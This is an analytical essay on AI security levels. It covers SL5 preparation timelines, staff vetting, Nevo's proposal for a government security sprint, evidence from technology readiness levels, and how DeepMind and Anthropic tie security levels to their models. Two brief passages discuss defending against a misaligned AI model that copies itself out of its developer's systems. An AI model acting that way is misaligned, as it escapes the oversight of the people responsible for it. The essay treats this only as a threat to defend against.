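The standard sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to what they can access. These levels grade jobs and are unrelated to SL1 to SL5. Only people at SenL-5 may enter the secure areas without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, and for the top two levels the company also interviews the applicant and referees. The company repeats the screening every 18 months for the lowest level and every 13 months for the highest. A secure building is of little use until enough people have been cleared for SenL-5 to staff it in pairs and escort everyone else.

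No one has published timings for this private scheme, so the nearest comparison is a government clearance. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site, reported in 2026 that an initial Top Secret clearance for someone in the defence industry took 243 days on average: 20 days to start the case, 97 to investigate and 126 to reach a decision. A Secret clearance took 197 days.

Such figures are less exact than they look. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), an official summary, gives 60 days for the investigation stage of high-risk cases, but it counts only the fastest 90 per cent. *What DCSA Actually Does*, a guide for employers on a rival recruitment site, cites a December 2025 government audit that found that 86 per cent of the agencies' timing data was inaccurate and that a third of it was off by more than 20 per cent.

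Government agencies shorten the wait for vetting by letting people start work on a preliminary decision. The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from partial data, that about 80 per cent of those under vetting start this way. The SL5 standard also allows provisional access, with extra safeguards, but the practice is riskier under SL5 because RAND gave OC5 attackers its top score for planting an agent among a company's staff.

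In *Security*, Thiergart considered US clearances too slow for the AI industry, which also employs many non-US citizens. In the June text, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* is more open to government help and describes two paths. The first is a formal partnership with the government, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. The second is the private scheme, which companies can run themselves. *Personnel Screening* calls vetting at the highest tiers an active area of research.

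### A worked schedule

Suppose a company wants SL5 running by 1 January 2030, the end of the Task Force's window. Activation takes six months, so the company has to decide by 1 July 2029 and have the slow items ready by then. The lead times below are assumptions, and those for the building and the chips are guesses consistent with "years". The staff figure is the eight months a Top Secret clearance takes, plus an assumed four months for recruiting people and setting up the programme.

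| Slow item | Assumed lead time | Latest start for SL5 on 1 January 2030 | Latest start for SL5 on 1 January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30 months | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| Facility | 24 months | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2026 |
| Staff | 12 months | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2027 |

A company that draws up this plan in December 2026 can still meet the 2030 date if it opens talks with its chip supplier within the month. If it needs SL5 a year earlier, it is already eleven months late in starting on the chips and five months late in starting on the building. More money will not necessarily help. If the company starts everything on 1 January 2027, it gets its chips in July 2029 and reaches SL5 in January 2030, a year after it needed to. In the meantime, it could at least get part of the protection from the finished building and the vetted staff.

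By the same figures, a company that does the slow work in advance keeps the option of reaching SL5 six months after deciding to. A company that hasn't done it would need three years, because it would first have to wait 30 months for the chips.

The date of need could plausibly shift by a year. The standard gives the target as "2028/2029", while the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives it as 2028.

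The example also tests the false-precision objection. If each lead time is wrong by a fifth in either direction, the chips take 24 to 36 months, the building about 19 to 29 and the staff about 10 to 14. The chips and the building might swap places in the order, but hiring still starts last, and the company should still start the other two in 2027 at the latest. The plan also would not change much if the experts moved SL5 up or down by half a level, since a planner who thought the list somewhat too strict would begin with the same two items. Experts disagree widely about what SL5 requires, but this affects the order of slow work less than one would expect.

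SL5's lack of detail begins to matter when a company has to sign a construction contract. The Task Force has not settled whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. A company can choose a site, reserve electricity and approach suppliers without knowing the answer, but it cannot finish the drawings. A rough level is precise enough for the first year of such a project, so the Task Force has about a year to supply the detail before its absence causes delays.

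### Nevo's sprint

Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, applied the same reasoning to government spending in a proposal for a national sprint, published by IFP in 2025. The proposal called for the White House to coordinate two to three years of work by the defence, energy and commerce departments, the intelligence agencies and the research funders.

Nevo thinks companies will spend too little on security, even though they want to protect their property. Some people think companies can manage this alone, and War on the Rocks, which disagrees, reports their argument that firms already have strong incentives to act responsibly and don't need heavy regulation. But a company bears only part of the harm from a theft or a hidden change to its model. If a foreign state plants a back door for use in wartime, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security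 also falls behind competitors that don't. This is a good argument for public money, though it doesn't show how much is needed.

The proposal has five areas:

- **Hardware:** release government technology against tampering and signal leaks to chip makers, fund research on better protection, and map where components come from.
- **Software:** audit the code that AI companies already use, and develop tools for rewriting weak parts or proving mathematically that they behave as they should.
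- **People:** screen staff with access to sensitive systems, control what they can reach, and protect them from threats and extortion.
- **Facilities:** build data centres that can withstand a state.
- **Joint operations:** share intelligence about attackers, and stage attacks on important AI systems every quarter.

SL5 links the five areas on this list by giving chip researchers and building engineers the same attacker to plan against. None of the areas depends on an exact definition of SL5, and Nevo thinks each action is worth taking even if the larger programme never starts.

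The quarterly attacks address the objection about checklists because they would directly test whether a system stops capable attackers. The NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA, which are about as close to a hostile intelligence service as testers can get, would attack the systems using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Companies would have to fix the serious weaknesses quickly.

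Nevo proposes three stages for SL5 facilities. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and whether it could convert existing sites. It would then build small pilots that could run finished models but not train large new ones. Engineers would use the pilots to test equipment and train staff. A pilot could also secure a model in an emergency if the model was found to be dangerous only after training. Finally, the government would build full-size centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. It would own them, and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories.

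A hypothetical example shows why starting small is attractive. Suppose a full centre costs $20 billion, a pilot costs $1 billion, and there is a one in four chance of ever needing the full centre. Suppose also that after a year of running the pilot, it will be clear whether the full centre is needed. Starting with the pilot and building the full centre only if necessary costs 1 + 0.25 × 20, or $6 billion on average, compared with $20 billion for building the full centre now.

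However, this saving delays SL5. In the schedule above, work on the facility had to begin by 1 July 2027. If the pilot project takes all of 2027, work on the full centre runs from January 2028 to January 2030, and SL5 is running in July 2030, six months late. A planner can recover some of this time by securing land and ordering materials with long delivery times during the pilot, though some of that money may be wasted. The pilot would also provide some protection during the delay. But the proposal understates the conflict between the advice to start now and the advice to test first.

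### Cost, lost work and the wrong threat

Preparation for SL5 may be wasted. Plante Moran describes small defence contractors spending millions on secure rooms before they know whether they have won the contract that requires them. An AI company that orders special chips and shielded buildings takes the same risk on a larger scale.

Activation brings its own difficulties. Inside a Weight Enclave, engineers are not allowed to write and run code interactively, and every program must pass tests and be signed before it runs. Companies that train one model across several sites might have to carry data between them on encrypted disks, perhaps daily, and the authors concede that such training may prove infeasible. Thiergart warned in *Security* that dividing up information as strictly as the government does would reduce AI companies' productivity by a prohibitive amount, and that their engineers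 do not want to move to the desert to be near a remote data centre.

The largest cost of SL5 is probably lost revenue, because its network has no outside connection and a company could not sell access to a protected model over the internet. In 2025 Thiergart considered it an open problem whether a company could keep running models at SL5 at all. The standard allows this, but only for use within the company. That restriction is tolerable if the standard is right that a model's value will lie mainly in internal research. A company that still depends on subscription revenue would have a strong reason to delay the move to SL5, even if it was well prepared.

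Nevo responds that keeping the option open does not in itself slow anything down, because the painful measures are put off until they are worth it. That holds for lost productivity but less well for money, since the buildings and chips have to be paid for in advance, and the engineers who design them could have been working on something else.

The most serious risk is building defences against the wrong threat, because facilities and chips are hard to change afterwards. For example, suppose a model's weights take up two terabytes and the hardware caps outgoing data at 10,000 bytes a second. Copying the weights would take a little over six years, but copying a 10,000-byte file describing a valuable training method would take one second. The cap is an excellent defence against the theft of weights, but a company that had planned only for that threat would have spent its money on a barrier that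 does almost nothing to stop the theft of ideas.

The SL5 standard protects research secrets through measures such as the isolated network and staff vetting. Its building rules vary depending on whether a company fears only the theft of weights and keys or also sabotage, stolen ideas and AI systems that act on their own. A company must therefore decide which threats to defend against before it can choose its building rules, and the SL5 label does not specify those threats. Version 0.1 has no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned AI model that tries to copy itself out, but it treats such a model as a form of insider threat and suggests that defences against states would largely cover it.

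### Where the plan reads like a certificate

Thiergart and colleagues use stricter language than planning requires. Facilities "must comply with all SL5 requirements", and the company's chief security officer or a site manager serves as "accreditation authority". In the government's system, accreditation is a formal finding that a room meets the rules, which is required before anyone may use the room for secrets.

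The accrediting officer works for the company that wants to pass. This may simply be because the authors adapted rules that already required an accrediting official, and a company without government contracts has to give somebody that role. The arrangement makes sense as an internal milestone, since someone should check the shielding before the company moves the model weights in, and it spares the company a government review of up to seven months. But the authors ask whether self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government certification, and the SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* still lists the matter as unresolved in the June text.

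It is one of 17 open questions, three in the main text and 14 in an appendix. The three that the authors consider most important are whether private vetting can ever be good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect data designed to corrupt a model, and whether long-distance links between sites can be made safe from a state. Others concern the limit on outgoing data, for which the standard has no figure yet, and the shielding of the racks. The list of measures requires 100 decibels of shielding, but the appendix leaves open whether less would be enough.

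An assessor could not work with the SL5 standard, since some of its criteria are missing and others are under review. For example, it requires companies to screen all data from outside for hidden attacks, yet the standard states that the best available methods are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. A company can comply with that entry in full and remain open to the attackers SL5 is supposed to stop. The entry is still useful to a planner because it identifies a problem that needs years of research and therefore funding now.

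Pressure to turn the plan into a certificate is likely to come from those who want to offer companies incentives to meet it. Thiergart suggested in *Security* that governments could offer cheaper electricity, or exemptions from building regulations, to companies that reach a certain level. rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones* similarly proposes that the government speed up permits for large AI sites in return for security commitments. Such offers would help with the problem that Nevo identified, since security would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. But someone would have to determine whether a company had reached the level. Under version 0.1, the company's own security officer would do this, even though the company could gain much cheaper power from a favorable finding.

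## Technology readiness levels: evidence from an older planning scale

The SL5 standard is too new for anyone to know whether planning around it works, but technology readiness levels (TRLs), another numbered scale, have a much longer record. TRLs grade how far a new technology has come from an idea towards working equipment. NASA engineers invented them in the 1970s to understand one another, the US Department of Defense then used them for planning, and Congress later made reaching one of the levels a legal condition for approving weapons.

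### Nine steps from principle to flight

According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin devised the first technology readiness scale in 1974. NASA formally defined the scale's seven levels only in 1989 and expanded them to nine in the 1990s. Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar (2015), in *Technology readiness levels at 40*, trace the motive for the scale to a disagreement between researchers and mission planners over what counted as proof that a technology was ready. A researcher might call a device proven because it worked on a lab bench, while a planner wanted to know whether it would work in orbit.

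Four of the nine levels give the idea:

- **TRL 3:** analysis and experiments have shown that the central principle works.
- **TRL 6:** a model or prototype has worked in a "relevant environment", such as a chamber that imitates conditions in space.
- **TRL 7:** a prototype has worked in the real environment, which for a spacecraft means space.
- **TRL 9:** the finished system has flown successful missions.

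The scale is ordinal, so its levels are in order but the steps between them need not be equal. Going from TRL 6 to TRL 7 might take a month for a valve and ten years for a laser weapon. But each level refers to something that has either happened or not, which makes a rating easier to discuss. A research group that hands over a technology at TRL 5 is telling the recipients that nobody has yet shown a prototype working in relevant conditions. MITRE's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, a guide for defence buyers, recommends the levels as shorthand but says users must add expert judgement.

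### Cost growth in weapons programmes

The best evidence that the scale helps planners comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) urged the Pentagon to copy leading companies, which matured new technologies before putting them into products. In later annual reviews, GAO compared weapons programmes that had done this with those that had not. GAO counted a programme as mature if all its critical technologies (the new ones it could not do without) had reached TRL 7 when development began.

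| Review | Programmes reviewed | Development cost growth, mature start | Development cost growth, immature start | Growth if TRL 6 counts as mature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) | 52 | 4.8% | 34.9% | 18.8% |
| GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) | 62 | 2.6% | 32.3% | 8.4% |

In the 2007 review, the mature programmes were also less than a month late on average, and the immature ones were more than 20 months late.

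These are large differences for such a rough scale, but they rest on fewer programmes than the table suggests. For 2007, GAO had readiness ratings at the start of development for 37 programmes, of which 16 per cent, or about six, were mature. It had complete cost and schedule histories for only 27 programmes in the review. The average of 2.6 per cent is therefore based on at most about six programmes. Olechowski and colleagues cite the comparison as a study of 62 programmes, which overstates the strength of the evidence.

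The averages also give expensive programmes more weight. If every programme counts equally, development costs grew by 7 per cent for the mature group and 56 per cent for the immature one, an even wider gap. But equal weighting removes most of the gap in cost growth per finished weapon, changing the figures from under 1 per cent and 30 per cent to 21 and 31 per cent. The growth figure for programmes that met the TRL 6 threshold fell from 18.8 to 8.4 per cent in a single year, which probably reflects small samples more than better engineering.

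So the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Olechowski and colleagues also cite two other studies. Katz and colleagues studied 37 weapon systems and found that technology maturity had a statistically significant effect on schedule overruns. Azizian and colleagues found no significant correlation between holding a formal readiness assessment and a programme's performance. The two results are compatible, since mature technology could help a programme even if formally assessing it does not.

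### Prediction and cause

GAO did not try to trace particular overruns to their causes, and its comparison cannot establish that starting with mature technology saves money, because programmes that start that way may be easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that upgrades to existing weapons always overrun by 5 per cent and entirely new weapons by 35 per cent, however mature their technology is.

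| | Upgrades | New weapons | Average overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature start | 5 | 1 | 10% |
| Immature start | 4 | 17 | 29% |

Readiness has no effect in this example, yet the groups differ by 19 percentage points. Waiting for a new weapon's technology to mature would save nothing, but a budget officer who knew only the readiness rating would still be right to set aside more money for the immature programmes. Planners can use a level that predicts trouble without causing it, but a rule against starting below TRL 7 makes sense only if waiting helps.

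Good management could produce the same pattern, because careful programme offices tend to adopt several good practices together. An exploratory analysis by GAO (2019) covered 17 programmes and found significantly lower cost and schedule growth where managers had completed at least one of three practices, which included mature technology and an early design review. Defense One (2022) reported that practices such as the design review cut cost growth by 36 per cent and schedule growth by 31 per cent. With 17 programmes, it is hard to tell which practice was responsible for the lower growth. Heritage Foundation's *Congress Should Not Permit Negative GAO Report to Curtail Weapons Programs* rejects the focus on management and blames a defence budget it considers too small.

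The starting point is also a problem. GAO measures cost growth from the first full estimate, which the Pentagon generally makes when development begins. A programme that first spends four years maturing its technology discovers many of its difficulties before that estimate is made. The estimate will be more accurate, which helps planners, but the weapon may not be cheaper or arrive sooner.

Finally, the ratings came from the programme offices, and GAO did not validate most of them. It warned that it could not always reconstruct how mature a technology had been years earlier. An office that has to explain a large overrun may remember its technology as less ready than it seemed at the time.

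Readiness probably still makes a difference, since a part that fails late in development can force engineers to redesign everything around it. But a good rating doesn't guarantee success. The Expeditionary Fighting Vehicle, an amphibious troop carrier, had mature technologies and a stable design, but it broke down too often in tests before production. GAO considers its ratings better at revealing risk than at ruling it out, and RAND views its benchmarks in much the same way.

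The record of technology readiness levels bears on the dispute over AI security levels because it suggests that a scale can be useful without being precise. Assessors argue about whether a technology is at level 6 or 7, and the steps between levels vary in size, but the ratings still seem to give planners information they would want before signing a contract.

### From planning aid to legal gate

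The Pentagon has required TRLs in new procurement programmes since 2001. Its guidance expects TRL 4 at Milestone A, when technology development begins; TRL 6 at Milestone B, when full development begins; and TRL 7 at Milestone C, when production begins. GAO recommended TRL 7, rather than TRL 6, at the start of full development.

At first, most programmes went ahead without meeting either threshold. In its 2006 review, GAO found that only 10 per cent had started development with every critical technology at TRL 7. Only 23 per cent met even the Pentagon's easier standard.

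Congress created a statutory certification for Milestone B in January 2006. According to FindLaw's text of the statute as in force in January 2024, the responsible official had to certify, relying on an independent review, that the technology "has been demonstrated in a relevant environment". TRL 6 uses the same words, although the statute does not mention TRLs. The official could not delegate the certification. A waiver was possible for critical national security objectives, but budget documents then had to state prominently that the programme had not met the requirements.

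This was a certification in the full sense until December 2024, when Congress replaced it with "factors to be considered". The U.S. Code now requires the official to confirm having considered 15 factors before granting approval, one of which is that the technology has worked in a relevant environment. On a natural reading, the official may find that the technology falls short on this factor and still approve the programme. The official must send Congress a written record of the decision within 15 days.

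U.S. Code's *Independent technical risk assessments*, a separate section of the law still in force in August 2026, requires, before Milestone B, an assessment that lists any critical technologies not yet proven in a relevant environment. Congress has thus kept the measurement but removed the required minimum, so the level is again information for a decision. A numbered scale can evidently change from a planning tool to a certification requirement and back, although in this case the change back took almost 19 years.

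Some of the Pentagon's most expensive projects bypass Milestone B at the start by using a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. This route is meant to deliver a prototype or a fielded system within five years, and the law excludes it from its definition of major programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes entered this route between 2018 and 2025 with technologies at TRL 6 or below, some of them at TRL 3 or 4. It also found that eleven programmes had not identified any critical technologies when they started, so there was nothing to rate. The Army's XM30 combat vehicle programme took seven years to identify its critical technologies, several of which turned out to be immature.

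The F-15EX fighter, by contrast, started with critical technologies at TRL 7 or higher and reached full-rate production within five years. This illustrates the value of maturity, but the F-15EX is also an updated version of an aircraft that first flew in 1972, which may also explain its speed. GAO recommended that programmes on the fast route either start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

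### Ratings under pressure

Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and sorted their difficulties with the scale into 15 kinds. A later paper, *Technology readiness levels* (Olechowski, Eppinger and colleagues, 2020), gives the number of interviews as 19, which is enough to show what difficulties can arise but too few to show how common they are.

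A technology's rating depends heavily on who assigns it. The person who understands a technology best is often the one who leads its development, and that person may be optimistic, short of money or reluctant to admit that years of work have failed. A manager at the tractor maker John Deere told Olechowski and colleagues that whoever favours a technology will inevitably rate it higher than everyone else. Honest reviewers also disagree. At the aircraft maker Bombardier, one might ask for a physical test where another thought a simulation would be enough.

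A technology readiness rating can at least be checked. The Airborne Laser, a weapon carried on a Boeing 747 and meant to shoot down missiles, had seven critical technologies. Its programme office had reported one of them, the control of the high-power beam, as fully mature. According to GAO, the office later lowered the rating because nobody had yet demonstrated the technology in a realistic environment.

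A single TRL for a whole system can also mislead. If a machine has three critical parts, two at TRL 9 and one at TRL 3, the average is (9 + 9 + 3) / 3, or 7. That would meet GAO's threshold even though one essential part is barely past the idea stage. The usual alternative is to give the system the rating of its least mature part, here TRL 3, which is safer but can cause needless alarm. An engineering manager at BP described new valves at TRL 3 that lowered the rating of an entire blowout preventer, the device that seals an oil well in an emergency, although a short pressure-chamber test could have raised the valves to TRL 5. Neither method measures how much work remains, which is what anyone setting lead times most needs to know.

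A system can also be unready even when all its parts are ready. Five months into development of the Aerial Common Sensor, an Army spy plane, the contractor reported that the equipment was too heavy for the aircraft, and the Army later cancelled the contract. The equipment would have been too heavy even if all six critical technologies had received perfect ratings. Some engineers have tried to rate the connections between parts and combine all the ratings into a system score. A team at John Deere tried one such formula but abandoned the mathematics.

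Funding incentives make these problems worse. In 2007 GAO observed that programme managers are rewarded mainly for keeping their funding, which encourages low cost estimates, optimistic schedules and the suppression of bad news. The same incentive now extends well beyond weapons. *From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces how the scale became an instrument of European innovation policy. The EU's Horizon 2020 research programme used TRLs to decide who was eligible for funding, which gave applicants a reason to report whatever level the funder asked for. However, the evidence for inflated ratings consists of interviews and incentives, and none of these studies measures how large the inflation is.

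### Demonstration against an adversary

Security levels share most of these weaknesses and lack the main safeguard, which is that engineers must test a prototype in realistic conditions to reach TRL 7. Security is harder to test this way because attackers who meet a strong defense look for another way in, whereas the vacuum of space does not change in response to preparation. A staged attack by a hired team is closer to TRL 6 than to TRL 7, because the team can imitate only part of what a foreign intelligence service would do.

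A demonstration of security also goes out of date faster. Under NASA's handbook, a part keeps TRL 9 only if its configuration and environment both stay the same. An identical unit used in a different configuration drops to TRL 5. With such a rule, a security rating would lapse whenever an important new attack technique appeared, often without the company knowing.

Security outcomes are also harder to count. GAO could compare weapons programmes because overruns show up in budgets. If ten companies at SL2 and ten at SL3 all reported no thefts over five years, both levels might have been sufficient, nobody might have made a serious attempt, or thieves might have succeeded without being detected. A comparison like GAO's would not distinguish between these cases. For the same reason, an inflated security rating can go unnoticed much longer than an inflated readiness rating, which a failed test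 or late delivery eventually exposes.

The evidence from readiness levels therefore applies most directly to the long-lead equipment for SL5, such as chips that protect their own memory. Engineers can build a prototype of such a chip, rate its readiness and expect delays if the rating is low. But a TRL 9 rating shows only that the chip works as designed, not that the system around it would stop an attack by a state.

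## Company safety policies and the EU code of practice: levels as commitments

AI companies and European regulators have used security levels much as Congress used readiness levels when it made one a condition for approving weapons. However, nobody can demonstrate protection against theft as clearly as engineers can show that a prototype has worked. Among the companies, Google DeepMind has done the most to tie RAND's levels to its own models. It published four versions of its policy between May 2024 and April 2026, changing both the levels and what it said about them.

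### Google DeepMind's recommended levels

DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that could cause severe harm. It defines capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people with modest resources carry out a devastating biological attack, and pairs most of them with a security level for the model's weights.

In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind (2024) used its own five security levels, numbered 0 to 4. Level 1, the first step above normal industry practice, was roughly equivalent to RAND's level 3, and level 4 to RAND's level 5. The company had not yet decided which threshold required which level. An otherwise critical review, *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, praised the inclusion of RAND equivalents, although RAND had not yet published its final report. Without them, an outsider could easily have mistaken DeepMind's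 level 1 for something like RAND's level 1 (SL1), which is meant to stop only amateurs.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) dropped its own scale and used RAND's. The pairings have changed little since.

| Version | Model that helps with mass-casualty weapons or severe cyberattacks | Model that greatly speeds up AI research | Model that can automate AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Not assigned | Not assigned | Not assigned |
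| 2.0 (February 2025) | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Level 2+ | Level 3 | Level 4 |

Since version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind has recommended each level as the minimum that the whole field of frontier AI should apply, adding that its own security may often be higher. Strictly speaking, this is advice to an industry that includes DeepMind, but readers tend to take it as a promise. For example, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), an analysis by a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, describes the company as committing to a higher security standard.

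Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) commits the company to a rule for deciding when a risk is acceptable. A model past a threshold may go forward if its weights have the recommended level of security. It may also go forward if the company "otherwise" judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models, or if the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. So the framework does not strictly require any security level.

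Earlier versions were firmer about what would happen if security lagged behind. In version 1.0, DeepMind said it would put development or deployment on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing, so that no model crossed a threshold without suitable protection. In version 2.0, the response "may involve" a hold. The corresponding passages in versions 3.0 and 3.1 do not mention a hold.

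DeepMind's argument for addressing the whole field is that strong security at one company achieves little if a thief can get an equally dangerous model elsewhere. Suppose three companies each hold such a model, and a thief has a 60 per cent chance of stealing each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of getting at least one model is about 94 per cent. If one company cuts the thief's chance of stealing its model to 10 per cent, the overall chance falls only to about 86 per cent. If all three do so, it falls to about 27 per cent.

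This is a good reason to want a common minimum, but not to let a company judge its security by comparison with its competitors. If all three companies adopted DeepMind's rule, each could call its security adequate because it matched the other two, while the thief's chance of succeeding against each could stay at 60 per cent.

### The plus sign in level 2+

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised the recommendation for misuse from level 2 to "Security Level 2+". The new level builds on RAND's SL2 by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. These may include an insider-risk team, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and a 24-hour response team.

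Level 2+ is therefore aimed at much the same attackers as SL3. However, RAND defines SL3 as likely to stop them, whereas DeepMind says only that the extra measures are designed to address the risk. DeepMind also explains its recommended level for models that help with biological or chemical weapons by arguing that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be capable of stealing it with an OC3-level attack. A reader therefore can't tell how close Level 2+ comes to SL3. Calling the level 2+ is more honest than rounding up to SL3, but the label is less informative than a RAND level because it doesn't name a class of attacker that the system should stop.

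The same version introduces some lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. DeepMind recommends no particular security level for these thresholds and judges case by case whether protection is adequate.

DeepMind also applies the levels to the risk of an AI model copying itself out of the company's systems. It acknowledges in a footnote that RAND's scale was not designed for this and says it uses the scale because it is the most useful reference available. This is a reasonable use of a shared vocabulary, but RAND's levels describe an attacker's people, money and time, and a model already running inside the company's network needs none of these to begin an attack.

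### Anthropic's own numbers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a separate scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. RAND's SL3 covers only protection against theft, while the similarly named ASL-3 combines a security standard with a deployment standard meant to stop customers from misusing the model. A company could therefore meet SL3 and still fail ASL-3 if its chatbot helped someone make a weapon.

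ASL-3's security standard also differs from RAND's SL3. In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic listed the attackers that ASL-3 should stop, including organised criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, a handful of other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders. RAND does not exclude sophisticated insiders from SL3, so a company might meet ASL-3's security standard and still miss SL3 because a skilled employee with real access could take the weights.

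A list of attackers in and out of scope is in some ways better than a bare number. Anthropic's list shows readers that the company did not claim, under ASL-3, to stop a foreign intelligence service that had singled it out. But the company controls the list and can change it. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect about a week before Anthropic announced ASL-3 protections for a new model, added an exclusion for sophisticated insiders, so the same label covered fewer attackers. A company that uses RAND's scale cannot narrow a level's meaning so easily, because readers can check its claims against RAND's published definitions.

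Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. DeepMind similarly recommends levels to the field. Anthropic's plans for stronger security had been conditions it had to meet before going ahead, and they became published goals on which it reports progress. In the terms used for RAND's levels, they moved from commitments towards planning targets. The GovAI analysis credits Anthropic with promising to publish reports on its models' risks and to seek outside review of them under certain conditions, and suggests that DeepMind do something similar.

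### What an outsider could compare

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twelve developers with policies of this kind. The policies use several different sets of company-specific terms, which makes them harder to compare. RAND hoped its levels would solve this problem.

Sella Nevo's 2025 proposal for IFP criticizes version 2.0 of DeepMind's safety policy for recommending only SL2 for a model that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. Nevo pointed out that SL2 should stop professional opportunists but not crime syndicates or insiders. He could make this criticism without inside knowledge of DeepMind's network because the threshold and the meaning of SL2 were both public. If DeepMind had promised "robust, industry-leading protection", he would have had no specific standard to criticize.

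The level also helps readers see where the two sides differ. DeepMind argued that the people who would benefit most from help with a biological weapon have few resources and so are unlikely to steal the model. But one group could steal the weights and another could use them. A criminal gang could sell them, and an angry employee could post them online for anyone to download. DeepMind itself says that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging. Nevo's argument is stronger, at least for biological weapons.

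DeepMind's case is stronger on cyberattacks. It accepted that a stolen model could do harm but expected AI to improve defences as well, so stricter security might not justify slowing innovation. Nevo expects defenders to adopt AI more slowly than attackers because they need testing and approvals and must cover every important system. Neither measures how quickly each side adapts, though the choice between SL2 and SL3 depends heavily on it.

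Nevo's criticism of OpenAI was shorter and vaguer. He complained that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, benchmarks or processes, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework named no RAND level, so he could say that a commitment was missing but couldn't identify the attackers that OpenAI's plans failed to address. Since then, according to the GovAI analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a separate document meant to meet their legal obligations in California and the EU. To find out what either company has promised about security, an outsider now has to read two documents and work out how they fit together.

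Nevo's criticisms support RAND's claim that the levels work as a common language. They also reveal an incentive not to name a level. DeepMind named one and drew the specific criticism that it was too low, while OpenAI named none and avoided that criticism. A company's lawyers might conclude that it is safer not to use the vocabulary at all. If so, the levels will be most informative about the companies that least need watching, unless regulators or customers require every company to name one.

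The levels let Nevo compare what the companies had promised in writing, not how secure they were. DeepMind's actual security may have been well above SL2, as the framework suggests, and OpenAI's may have been better or worse than DeepMind's. The written terms matter for a public commitment, but a thief's chance of success depends on the security actually in place.

### A promise about a definition

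In version 2.0 of its safety policy, DeepMind uses "controls and detections" to mean RAND's goals, although the phrase suggests the benchmark. Any promise therefore concerns the level definition, and the phrase "generally aligned" allows some departure even from that.

A company can break a promise to meet SL2 without anyone being able to prove it. A theft of its model weights would not be proof, because a system that is likely to stop any single attack can still fail under repeated ones. Nor would a year without a theft show that the company had kept its promise, since there may have been no attempts.

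Companies can use a better test for the lower levels. OC2 attackers are lone professionals with up to $10,000 each, and a company can hire such people. If ten of them attacked separately and all failed, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that such an attacker succeeds less than about 26 per cent of the time, because a defence that stopped only 74 per cent of attacks would stop ten in a row about one time in twenty. The ten attack budgets would total at most $100,000.

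At higher levels the same exercise soon becomes impractical:

| Level | Attackers to imitate | Budget for ten trials, at RAND's ceiling | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | OC2 | $100,000 | Finding independent testers |
| SL3 | OC3 | $10 million | Placing testers as insiders |
| SL4 | OC4 | $100 million | State powers such as wiretaps |
| SL5 | OC5 | $10 billion | Almost everything |

The 26 per cent figure assumes that the testers are as good as real attackers and do not all try the same thing, so it would be somewhat optimistic in practice. Still, a commitment to SL2 could have a definite test without relying on a checklist. For instance, a company might promise that by a certain date ten outside testers working within OC2's limits will have attacked its stored weights, and that a named auditor will publish how many got in.

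DeepMind makes no commitment this definite. It says its infrastructure undergoes penetration testing, in which hired experts try to break in, and it lists exercises that imitate well-resourced attackers among the measures that level 2+ may include. It sets no required result for either. As the GovAI analysis points out, the framework does not specify when outside experts would be involved or what information they would get. The framework's short section on governance does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. In effect, DeepMind decides which level to recommend, whether its security is adequate without that level, and whether it has met its own commitments.

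Versions 3.0 and 3.1 of DeepMind's framework justify choosing goals over benchmarks by quoting RAND's disclaimer that the benchmarks are not a compliance regime. The quotation is accurate, but RAND wrote the disclaimer for a reference work, which made no security promises that anyone needed to check. DeepMind's framework publicly states the conditions under which the company considers dangerous models safe enough to develop and release. RAND's disclaimer explains why the benchmark is a poor test of whether those conditions are met, so a company that borrows the level has to provide a better test.

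Defenders of DeepMind's approach could reply that a loose commitment is better than none, and that demanding a strict test would drive companies back to vague language. This argument has some force, given how OpenAI fared. Publishing too much about a company's defences can also be dangerous. But a company can name an independent checker without publishing its network diagrams, and it can state in advance what result would count as a failure.

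### The EU code's drafts

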